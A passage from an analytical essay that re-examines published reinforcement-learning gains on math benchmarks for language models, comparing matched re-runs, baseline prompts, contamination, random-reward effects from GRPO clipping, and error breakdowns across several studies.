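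The second re-run has its own flaw in the Oat-Zero comparison. Tu and colleagues say they averaged every score over 32 sampled answers. But all six scores for each Oat-Zero model correspond to whole numbers of correct problems, which would rarely happen with averages over 32 samples. Tu and colleagues probably used one greedy answer per problem for Oat-Zero, as its developers had, but sampled answers from the base models. If so, the re-run didn't compare Oat-Zero with its base models under the same decoding settings, and Oat-Zero's AIME scores are as noisy as those from a single run.

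A uniform harness can therefore favour RL even when the people running it are sceptical of RL. But it doesn't always underestimate base models. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 37.5% on average across five benchmarks. Tu and colleagues got a lower AIME 2024 score, 15.6%, while Liu and colleagues got a similar five-benchmark average, 38.2%, with no template. The errors seem worst for the small models.

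The Qwen2.5-1.5B base model's score of 3.3% should not serve as a baseline until someone reruns the model with worked examples in the prompt. This would be an easy check, and such examples greatly improved the 1.5B Math model's score on MATH-500 in Liu and colleagues' tests. Comparisons between distilled models are safer because their scores depend less on the harness.

### AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and overfitting

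AIME 2025 seems to be harder than AIME 2024 for nearly all models, so a lower score on it is weak evidence of overfitting on its own. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite such drops to argue that RL models overfit, but models without RL also did worse. The 1.5B distilled model fell from 28.7% to 22.3% without any RL, and the 7B one from 52.3% to 39.0%. The supervised models OpenThinker2 and OpenR1 dropped 12.0 and 12.8 points.

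Comparing the gains over the starting models on the two exams removes this effect:

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B distilled | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | 1.5B distilled | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | 1.5B distilled | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
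| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |

DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero kept almost all of their gains on the newer exam, so they show no sign of overfitting. FastCuRL and STILL-3 kept less, but the difference between each model's gains on the two exams is only about one standard error, counting only variation across seeds. LIMR and Oat-Zero lost their entire gains, and seed noise is very unlikely to explain that. Tu and colleagues also found that the 7B Oat-Zero model gained 0.1 points on AIME 2025, compared with 11.0 on AIME 2024.

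Overfitting during RL is one possible reason. Developers may also have chosen checkpoints that did well on AIME 2024. But even before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 20.7% to 8.7% between the two exams, which suggests that its pretraining data may have included some older problems.

Tu and colleagues tested for such contamination by showing models only the first part of each problem. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025. A small Llama model correctly answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems and also none from AIME 2025. Correct guesses about the missing text would hardly explain such a large difference between the two model families. On a control set of factual questions, Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing the text.

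Among the newer Qwen3 base models, the signs of contamination are weaker for AIME 2024 than for MATH-500. When given 80% of each problem's text, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58.2% of the MATH-500 problems, but only three of the 30 from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B has partly memorized older problems, RL could make it retrieve those answers more reliably, and that gain would vanish on a new exam. The benchmark and the starting model would then be more at fault than RL.

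Another possible explanation is the difficulty of AIME 2025. The starting model scores 8.7%, which amounts to between two and three of the 30 problems. If most of the rest are far beyond it, a real but modest gain in reliability would barely change the score.

### Which gains survived matched budgets

Tu and colleagues gave each model the same sampling budget (the number of answers drawn per problem), prompt family and answer checker, and concluded that several widely cited gains shrink substantially or disappear. Their main table shows how far each trained model's score fell below its published score, not how much it improved over its starting model. Subtracting each starting model's score, which they list separately, from the trained model's score gives the gains below.

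| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, re-run | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 1.5B distilled | 46.7 | 30.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| STILL-3 | 1.5B distilled | 39.3 | 31.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B distilled | 43.1 | 38.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Nemotron-Research v1 | 1.5B distilled | 48.1 | 45.6 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| Polaris-7B | 7B distilled | 72.6 | 66.5 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
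| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 14B distilled | 78.6 | 77.3 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 35.9 | 27.8 |

Two gains disappeared and five survived. Polaris-7B scored 6.1 points below its published result but still beat its starting model by 13.2 points. The 14B AceReason model gained more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, the opposite of what overfitting to the older exam would produce. The 7B AceReason model, which is not in the table, gained 12.6 points on AIME 2024, close to the 13.5 its developers reported.

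These results considerably weaken the first re-run's conclusion that RL seldom helps distilled models. Longer and larger training runs may be one reason for the difference. Open-RS3 is a checkpoint taken after only 50 training steps, and Dang and Ngo estimate that DeepScaleR's training cost $3,629, more than eighty times as much as their own. Cost can't fully explain the difference, because they estimate that STILL-3 cost $2,268, and it showed no measurable gain.

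DAPO's gain is too large for a badly measured base model to explain. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of it, which was trained to follow the format, scored 17.2%, and DAPO beat that version by 34 points. On AIME 2025, DAPO beat it by 23 points.

Some models scored higher in the re-run than their developers had reported. DAPO scored 1.6 points above its published figure, and Polaris-7B beat its published AMC score by 4.6 points. Nemotron-Research fell 8.7 points short on Minerva but beat its published scores by 6.4 points on AMC and 4.3 on OlympiadBench. These mixed results look more like the effect of different prompts, answer checkers and dataset versions than of consistent exaggeration. The size of a drop also depends on which earlier score is used for comparison. STILL-3's drop on AIME 2024 shrinks from 7.9 points to 1 when the re-run is compared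 with an earlier score of 32.5% quoted by Dang and Ngo.

Tu and colleagues list sampling budgets first among the causes of these differences, but this seems wrong for most of the table. Averaging over 64 answers instead of 32 doesn't raise pass@1. A larger budget raises a score only when extra attempts can improve the metric, as with pass@k and majority voting.

The gain measured by pass@k depends heavily on k. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with its starting model at equal k. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points at pass@1, 0.6 at pass@5 and 0.2 at pass@10. On AIME 2025 the lead shrank more slowly, from 4.4 to 3.6 and then 2.2 points. On AIME 2024, therefore, RL mostly made the model more reliable on problems that the starting model could solve within ten attempts. The paper's main results give a pass@1 gain of 8.0 points on AIME 2025, not 4.4, so even one group's estimate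 of the same gain is uncertain by a few points.

Later work may further reduce the gains over base models. Lyu's October 2026 paper cites a study in which fine-tuned models, including SimpleRL-Zoo, largely lose their lead over their base models. That would contradict SimpleRL-Zoo's gains of about 13 points on MATH-500 in the first re-run, unless the base models scored higher under different evaluation conditions. This is quite possible, given the 15-point disagreement over Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

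## Starting models reported below their usual scores

The two groups whose scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B differed by 15 points were both trying to measure base models fairly. Developers presenting a new training method have less reason to search for settings that suit the starting model. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers with those that Alibaba or Hochlehnert and colleagues had published for the same models. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the reference score, and in several cases the trained model also scored below it. The three researchers infer that a better prompt, answer parser or temperature, or a few worked examples, could have produced the same improvement without training.

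Alibaba's scores come from prompts with worked examples, and Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare them with the scores of a trained model tested without examples. They argue that examples are easy to add, so a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat the scores obtained with them. That standard is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show how the trained model would have scored with the same examples.

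### The seven papers

The best known of the seven are the spurious-rewards paper by Shao and colleagues and the paper on training with a single problem by Wang, Yang and colleagues. Three others reward a model for its own confidence, which requires no answer key: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. The last two are *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) and *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). (The 2026 dates are those of the conference versions, which came out after the essay.)

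The suspected causes in the table come from Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a second-hand summary of the essay.

| Paper | What the training rewards | Suspected reason for the low starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Correct, wrong, boxed or randomly chosen answers | None named |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Correct answers to one problem | Very low temperature; different procedures before and after RL |
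| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Low entropy | Starting model doesn't follow the GSM8K answer format |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty, a measure of confidence | No worked examples; unsuitable answer format |
| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* | Low entropy | Very low temperature |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Agreement with the model's own majority answer | Temperature or prompt |
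| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | High probability of the reference answer | Greedy decoding |

The temperature explanations look weak, because in tests by Karan and Du and by others, low temperatures raised base models' scores or barely changed them. The summary also lists the one-problem paper's temperature as 0.1, but Wang, Yang and colleagues write that they used greedy decoding for MATH-500, with Alibaba's evaluation code. The format and prompt explanations are much more believable, because either can easily lower a base model's score by ten points or more.

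*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, one of the seven papers, supports the essay's general argument. One of its three methods only adjusts the logits while the model is answering, without training data or changes to the weights. Any gain from that method is therefore available to the starting model through decoding alone.

Two of the papers trained Qwen2.5-Math models and tested them on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues trained the 7B model with rewards for correct answers, and Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on one problem. Other groups have also tested the same starting models on MATH-500, and the table compares the scores in percent.

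| Starting model | Start, as reported | Start, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Start, Tu and colleagues | Start, Liu and colleagues, no template | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 73.6 |

The reported gains are 28.8 points for the 7B model and 37.6 for the 1.5B model. Measured from the other starting scores, the 7B model gains between 9.2 and 13.9 points and the 1.5B model between 6.9 and 21.9. A better-measured start therefore removes between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gain, but both trained models still score above every starting score in the table. The smallest gain for the 1.5B model, 6.9 points, is close to the 7.4 points by which the true reward beat a format-only reward in the same paper. These two figures estimate the gain beyond formatting in quite different ways, so their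 agreement is mildly reassuring.

### The disputed 49%

The argument over the essay has centred on the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Three other evaluations put the model near 64%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, the SimpleRL-Zoo paper gives 63.6%, and the paper on Absolute Zero, an RL method, gives 64.8%.

The next table shows the gains Shao and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper. Its last column subtracts 64.3, instead of 49.4, from the trained model's score.

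| Reward | Reported gain | Score after RL | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any boxed answer | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| The model's majority answer | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |

The gain from the format reward shrinks to 1.5 points, which is well within chance on 500 problems. The other gains shrink by at least half but remain. The higher baseline also changes what the paper seems to show about random rewards. Their gain is 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from 49.4%, which justifies the claim that they nearly match, but 47% when measured from 64.3%. The 7.4-point gap between the two trained models is more trustworthy than these gains because it doesn't depend on the starting score.

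The gains from the format reward and from random rewards also depend on when training stops. In the June 2025 version, Shao and colleagues report scores at steps 150 and 300. At step 150, the format reward had added 22.0 points and random rewards had added 15.6. By step 300, the gains were 13.8 and 21.4 points. The model trained with the format reward was therefore 7.1 points above 64.3% at step 150 but 1.1 points below it at step 300, while the model trained with random rewards went from 0.7 points above it to 6.5 points above.

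The prompt explains nearly all of the difference between 49% and 64%. In Shao and colleagues' comparison of prompts, the starting model scored 63.2% with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt, almost exactly what the SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports, and Liu and colleagues got close to 50% with Alibaba's template. The 1.5B model's 36.0% also nearly matches the 36.2% that Shao and colleagues measured with Alibaba's default prompt. So 49.4% is an accurate score for the 7B model under the default prompt, but a poor baseline for a claim about what RL adds.

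### Scoring the trained model the same way

A reader of the essay objected that the better harness might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the gain from RL would be as large as reported. Chandak and colleagues subtracted a starting score measured in one way from a trained score measured in another, so even errors common to both models would not cancel. Determining the size of the gain requires running both models through the same harness.

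The same reader thought 49% quite believable, because Alibaba's own paper reports only 55.4% for this model with four worked examples. The essay's reply was that this figure is for the full MATH test set, not MATH-500. That is true, but MATH-500 is a sample of the full set, and a random sample of 500 problems would very rarely differ from the whole by nine points. The 55.4% is better understood as another score for the same model under a different prompt and harness.

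In response to the main objection, the authors agreed that someone should ideally re-run all the models under one setup. They had not done so because, as far as they knew, the seven papers had released no trained weights. The reader concluded only that the papers provide too little evidence for confidence in their claims, not that the gains are false. The authors framed their own point as a question: if changing the inference settings can raise accuracy, is RL improving reasoning? Both positions are easier to defend than the claim that trained models are worse than their starting models, which needs a matched comparison.

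Shao and colleagues published some of the missing evidence a few weeks later. They repeated the RL training with each of five prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing. They report that the runs with Alibaba's default prompt, the "Math Problem" prompt and SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt ended at similar scores. If the final score with correct rewards was about 78% in each case, the gain was about 29 points with the default prompt and 15 with SimpleRL-Zoo's.

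A better prompt helps the starting model a great deal and the trained model hardly at all, which counts strongly against the idea that it adds the same 15 points to both. However, each run produced different weights, so the experiment doesn't compare the same trained model under both prompts. A model trained with the default prompt might still score higher when tested with SimpleRL-Zoo's.

Of the seven groups, the Spurious Rewards team (Shao and colleagues) has come closest to replying, in the post it published with these results. The team accepts that baselines are hard to compare across papers because prompts differ, but maintains that its findings hold across prompts. It concedes more in the abstract of its February 2026 revision, where it now warns that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their capability. Wang, Yang and colleagues likewise acknowledge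 that format fixing may explain most of the improvement from some of their single training problems, and a large part of the improvement from their full training set of 1,209 problems. They argue that the best single problems produce gains beyond that.

The trained weights for both papers are now public. The Spurious Rewards team links to its models, and Wang, Yang and colleagues have released theirs, one of which Shao and colleagues cite in their experiments. Anyone with a few GPUs could run these models and their starting models through the same evaluation harness. ICML 2026 accepted the paper by Shao and colleagues, and ICLR 2026 published those by Zhao and colleagues and by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, but acceptance doesn't show what the starting models would score with a better prompt.

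### Why random rewards might raise a score

Even measured from a starting score of 64.3%, training with random rewards adds 6.5 points, although random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. One explanation is that the pretraining data included the test problems, so almost any training makes the model recall answers it has already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines this possibility using random rewards and two misleading ones. The first misleading reward is inverted, giving 0 to correct solutions and 1 to incorrect ones. The second gives 1 to solutions that match the model's own majority answer when that answer is wrong. A model that improves under an inverted reward can't have learned the mathematics from the reward, so it probably already had the ability or the answers.

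Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can answer many MATH-500 problems from an incomplete question, which supports this explanation. But recall of stored answers can't be the full explanation. Shao and colleagues asked the model to write 999 in base six, a MATH-500 problem, and it answered 4323 instead of 4343. When they changed 999 to 1000, it answered correctly. A model reciting a memorized answer would be more likely to get the original right and the variant wrong. But when Shao and colleagues retold the problem in a different setting, the model stopped writing Python, so it does seem to respond to familiar wording.

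*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination does not affect its experiments, because none of its training datasets appears among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses only the problems used for RL, and the model may still have seen the test problems.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose a broader explanation called model–task alignment, which they measure by the starting model's pass@k on the task. They find that many surprising results, such as learning from one example or from inaccurate rewards, occur only where this pass@k is already high. On harder tasks, the model learns little from the unusual methods, while standard RL still works. Contamination could produce a high pass@k, but so could ordinary training on similar problems.

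Neither explanation says how a random reward changes the weights in a useful direction. A third line of work looks for the answer in the training algorithm. GRPO has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and gives solution i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. Training then raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If the rewards are random, every solution has an average advantage of zero, and the updates should cancel out over time.

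Shao and colleagues show that clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, prevents this cancellation. GRPO makes several updates on the same batch of solutions. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch, GRPO ignores updates that would push it further. A token that starts at 0.85 would reach its upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so random rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python, which is associated with correct answers.

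Without clipping, random rewards no longer raised the score on average, although a few runs still reached high accuracy by luck. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues then compared algorithms on the same model, again with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, which follow the true gradient of the expected reward more closely than GRPO does. Under GRPO, it rose in one training run and fell in another that differed only in the seed. They also tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good choices, and it drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. The toy problem confirms the bias, but the difference between the two GRPO runs suggests that a 21-point gain from random rewards may partly reflect a lucky training seed.

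Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, report results that none of these explanations fully accounts for. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the same stored solutions and random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to more task-focused data. When both were trained on solutions written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the solutions and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the starting weights. The test problems were synthetic arithmetic, so memorized test answers can hardly explain the gains.

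The most striking scores in this work are the best of 16 or 32 runs, and the averages are much lower. For example, one run raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across the 16 runs in that group was 4.5 points.

### Telling these explanations from a measurement error

A measurement error and a bias in GRPO could both contribute to the same reported gain. GRPO might push a model towards the answers it already boxes, and the extractor might then count more of them. In that case, the bias would explain why the weights changed, and the extractor's error would explain why the score rose. To find out whether a gain involves more than measurement, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

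| If the gain comes from | it should shrink when researchers |
|---|---|
| A badly measured starting model | give both models a suitable prompt and a lenient extractor |
| Test problems seen in pretraining | test on problems written later, of equal difficulty |
| A close fit between model and task | choose tasks on which the starting model has a low pass@k |
| Bias in the algorithm | replace GRPO with RLoo and keep the same harness |

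Comparisons between model families provide fairly good evidence that some of the gain is not a measurement error. Shao and colleagues measured the base model OLMo2-7B at only 9.0% on MATH-500, which left plenty of room for gains from better formatting, yet only rewards for correct answers improved it significantly. Those rewards could work only if the model sometimes gave answers that the grading program could read, so the format and random rewards also had something to reinforce. If poor formatting were all that held the model back, the format reward should have helped too.

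In another experiment, they rewarded boxed answers only in solutions that contained no Python, and the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This suggests that the original gain came from the switch to Python rather than from the boxes. But the restriction also discouraged the model's most accurate way of working, which could have hidden a real gain from better formatting. Rewards for correct answers still raised the score under the same restriction.

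The smaller gain on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 is consistent with either contamination or a reading failure, even though both exams ask for whole-number answers in the same format. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, and no substitute reward added more than 4.5 on AIME 2025. A reading failure that hides a fixed share of correct answers lowers the score by fewer points on a harder exam. In the re-run by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the starting model scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 8.7% on AIME 2025. If a gain from better formatting shrinks in the same proportion, 10.2 points become 4.3, which is within the range that Shao and colleagues observed.

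The pass@k test has a similar weakness. A starting model that boxes only some of its correct answers can still have a high pass@k and so look well aligned with the task. Wu and colleagues' finding that standard RL works on harder tasks is more informative, because on those tasks the starting model rarely gives a correct answer that the program can read, even in many attempts.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and identifies layers that it says cause a switch from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards. That rule would also select questions that the model had answered correctly before RL but in a place where the extractor didn't look. Rereading the pre-RL responses with a lenient extractor would remove those questions.

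A format gain may explain part of the results with OLMo-2. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem and put the answer after four hash signs. Training with random rewards then raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, so the model must have changed how it responds to the instruction, which includes where to put the answer. Scoring the same outputs strictly and leniently would show how much of the 48-point gain comes from putting the answer in the right place.

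## What remains of the gain when both models are measured alike

Chandak and colleagues compared scores before training from one harness with scores after training from another, so they couldn't determine how much RL had added. Several later studies control the measurement before estimating RL's contribution. Such a control can fail by leaving some measurement error in place or by removing part of what the training taught.

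### Training every model on the benchmark first

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) argue that base models score badly partly because the task is unfamiliar to them, so they make every model equally familiar with a benchmark before testing. Earlier work did this by fine-tuning each model on a training set, but when Wang and Heckel tried that with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its MATH-500 score varied by over 16 points depending on the set.

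Their own method uses RL in two stages. The first trains the model on a single problem with a known answer. The second uses the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model writes 32 solutions to each question, and those that reach the most common answer earn the reward.

Wang and Heckel applied this extra training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other groups had trained from it, including Oat-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo and LIMR. In published scores, those models averaged 27.07 points more than the base model. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the others. They conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning.

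That conclusion is too strong, because the second stage is a form of the training under study. When Shao and colleagues rewarded this base model for agreeing with its own majority answer, it gained 26.5 points on MATH-500, compared with 28.8 when they rewarded correct answers. The second stage is also long enough to count as real training, since the model writes about 38,400 solutions over 300 steps of four questions each. The comparison resembles a drug trial in which the placebo group takes a close relative of the drug. If both groups recover equally well, the drugs may be equally good, but the trial can't show that neither works.

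Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training models on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both, so it is unlikely that the models just settled on answers to particular questions. But both halves contain the same kind of mathematics, so the check can't distinguish a model that became better at mathematics from one that only became familiar with the format. A better control would be to train every model on very easy questions in the same format, because these questions could teach the format but very little mathematics.

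Part of the 27 points may also come from ordinary measurement differences. Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores from the original papers and measured only the "after" scores themselves. The base model's score comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured 50.6% on MATH-500 with the Qwen-Math template and 69.0% with no template. If the comparison uses the lower figure, a better prompt alone would have closed much of the gap.

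The Llama results show the same problem more clearly. The starting model is the 3B Llama that Liu and colleagues had trained on questions joined directly to their answers.

| Model | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| with Oat-Zero's RL | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gain | 49.4 | 5.8 |

A model that scores 40.5% after a short training run without an answer key could almost certainly do a good deal of mathematics beforehand, so the 49.4-point gain was a very poor measure of what it learned from RL. The RL-trained model's score also fell by 3.7 points. Different prompts and sampling settings could explain that fall, so the two columns probably differ in more than the extra training.

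DeepSeek's distilled model, by contrast, kept its lead over the base model, which shows that the procedure doesn't make all models score the same. Wang and Heckel limited solutions to 3,072 tokens, which usually hurts distilled models, so the true lead may be larger. But the distilled model learned from a stronger model's solutions, so its lead isn't evidence of a gain from RL.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that, for the Qwen2.5-Math models, published RL recipes with thousands of labelled problems seem to add little to what a short run with one labelled problem can achieve.

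### Matching the prompt, temperature and number of samples

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, compare released models without training them further. For each question, they check whether the model's normal output is correct and whether at least one of K samples is correct. They call the second property reachability, and its average over all questions equals pass@K. Both models in a pair receive the same questions, answer format, temperature and number of samples.

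The main test covers two pairs of models, each evaluated on GSM8K and questions from DART-Math, another collection of math problems. The table gives the results, in percent, for 300 DART-Math questions at a temperature of 0.8.

| Starting model and training | Normal output, before | Normal output, after | Correct in 200 samples, before | Correct in 200 samples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | 55.0 | 69.7 | 96.0 | 82.7 |
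| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL | 68.3 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 |

DAPO raised the normal score by 14.7 points but lowered the share of questions solved at least once in 200 samples by 13.3 points. Across the four comparisons, the RL-trained models correctly answered 11 to 68 questions that the base model had got wrong, but the base model had found all of those answers at least once in its 200 samples. The RL-trained models also gave wrong answers to 6 to 24 questions that the base model had got right.

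The two base models reached all but 12 and 18 of the 300 DART questions, so the test left little room for anything new to appear. Even a model that had learned a lot of mathematics would have gained most of its new correct answers on questions its base model could already reach. The result therefore doesn't prove that RL taught nothing new, and harder problems would test this better.

DAPO's measured loss of reach may also not reflect a real loss of ability. Tu and colleagues found that the model solves about half of the AIME 2024 problems, so it would be odd if it failed on one in six of these questions in all 200 attempts. RL may have trained it to repeat wrong approaches, or its answers may be cut off or fall outside the text that is scored. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of samples on 150 of the questions, DAPO's reach stayed at 85.3%. This rules out bad luck, but it doesn't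 show whether the model keeps making the same mistakes or the scorer keeps missing its correct answers. Scoring the same outputs with a more lenient extractor might help distinguish the two.

To measure how much the prompt contributes, they also took questions that the base model had got wrong in its normal output but right in at least one sample. With its own prompt format, the trained model correctly answered 58 of 125 such questions on GSM8K and 24 of 85 on DART. With the base model's prompt, it correctly answered 24 and 12, or 41% and 50% as many. These percentages are not shares of the score gain, because they ignore questions that the base model got right and the trained model got wrong.

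The shared prompt may hide some real improvement, since a trained model often does worse with a prompt it didn't train on. Chance may instead inflate the gain. Li and colleagues selected questions that the base model had missed once, and if its normal output varies between runs, it would get some of them right on a second run without any training. Questions that it already solved in over 35% of its samples were the most likely to change, and the model answered 85% to 92% of those correctly after RL. Running the base model a second time would show how many of these changes require RL.

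### Sorting the wrong answers

Another way to test for a format gain is to read the wrong answers and find the cause of each error. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* for Qwen3-4B-Base and several models they trained from it on about 5,000 prompts each. An error counts as a format error if the reasoning is correct but the answer is in the wrong form. Percentages in the table are out of the 500 MATH-500 problems.

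| Model | Correct | Format errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6 | 1.8 | 26.6 |
| RL on mathematics, rewards for correct answers | 79.8 | 0.6 | 19.6 |
| RL on chat prompts, rewards from a preference model | 79.2 | 0.8 | 20.0 |

RL on mathematics raised accuracy by 8.2 points, 1.2 from fewer format errors and 7.0 from fewer reasoning errors. The base model made only nine format errors in 500 responses, so better formatting could have added at most 1.8 points. This agrees with Lyu's finding that Qwen base models already box nearly all their answers to free-form mathematics problems.

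Yin and colleagues first used a small language model to classify the errors. It tended to label any response without a readable answer as a format error, so they added two rules. One counts endless repetition, leaked template tokens and restatements of the problem as reasoning errors. The other accepts a format error only if the correct answer appears near the end of the response or matches once the units are removed. They then checked every remaining format error for the models in the table by hand and reclassified three unfinished responses as reasoning errors.

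These rules make the format column fairly reliable, but the reasoning column also counts failures that aren't mathematical mistakes, such as a base model repeating one phrase until it hits the token limit. Some of the 7.0 points may therefore come from RL teaching the model to finish a solution properly, which worked examples in the prompt might also achieve.

The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. In that run, a preference model scored whole responses to everyday chat requests without an answer key, and only 4.4% of the requests concerned mathematics. The trained model still came within 0.6 points of the one trained on mathematics on MATH-500. It probably didn't learn much new mathematics from chat prompts, so most of the gain on that benchmark seems to come from better use of knowledge already in the base model. On AIME, which is harder, the model trained on mathematics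 had a somewhat larger lead, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

Format errors are rare here because the prompt tells the models to box their answers, and they do. In the same group's programming tests, however, Qwen3-8B-Base often wrote the two characters `\n` where its program needed a line break, so the program wouldn't run. Yin and colleagues converted these characters before scoring. This raised the base model's score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 9.8% to 43.1%, but added at most 0.8 points to the scores of the models trained with verifiable rewards. RL on mathematics brought the model to 65.7%, a gain of 22.6 points that would have been about 55 points without the repair.

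### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* examines the models' solutions to locate the gain. Its main experiment compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on the 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME exams. Both models use the same prompt, temperature, top-p and token limit. The developers removed known AIME problems from the training data and chose the checkpoint using separate problems. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

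Format can explain only a little of this rise. About 12% of the base model's AIME responses contained no final answer. If those responses had been correct as often as the others, the base model would have scored about 11.4%, which would account for 1.4 points of the 9.3-point rise. The test's answer format gave the trained model no special advantage, because its training prompt asked for a line starting with "Answer:" and the test asked for a boxed answer.

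The experiment then uses both models to generate each solution. At every step, each model ranks the possible next tokens. If their top-ranked tokens match, the program samples from the base model as usual. If they differ, it uses the RL model's top-ranked token. The table compares this method with weaker interventions on the base model.

| How the solution is written | Pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
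|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite wherever the models disagree | 14.7 | 51% |
| RL model's favourite wherever the models disagree | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.3 | 100% |

The RL model supplied only 4.0% of all tokens, or 4.5% if each response counts equally. The 95% interval for the share of the gain recovered is 77% to 109%, so the mixed solutions may be as good as the RL model's or noticeably worse. On MATH-500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one Llama pair.

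One solution shows how a single token can matter. An AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the pairs fall into two families. The base model never gave the correct answer, 117, in 16 attempts. In a mixed solution, the text adds 51 pairs from one family to 67 from the other and gets 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, but the RL model's was "Wait". The solution went on to check whether the families overlap, with the base model writing most of the check. They share one pair, so the total is 117.

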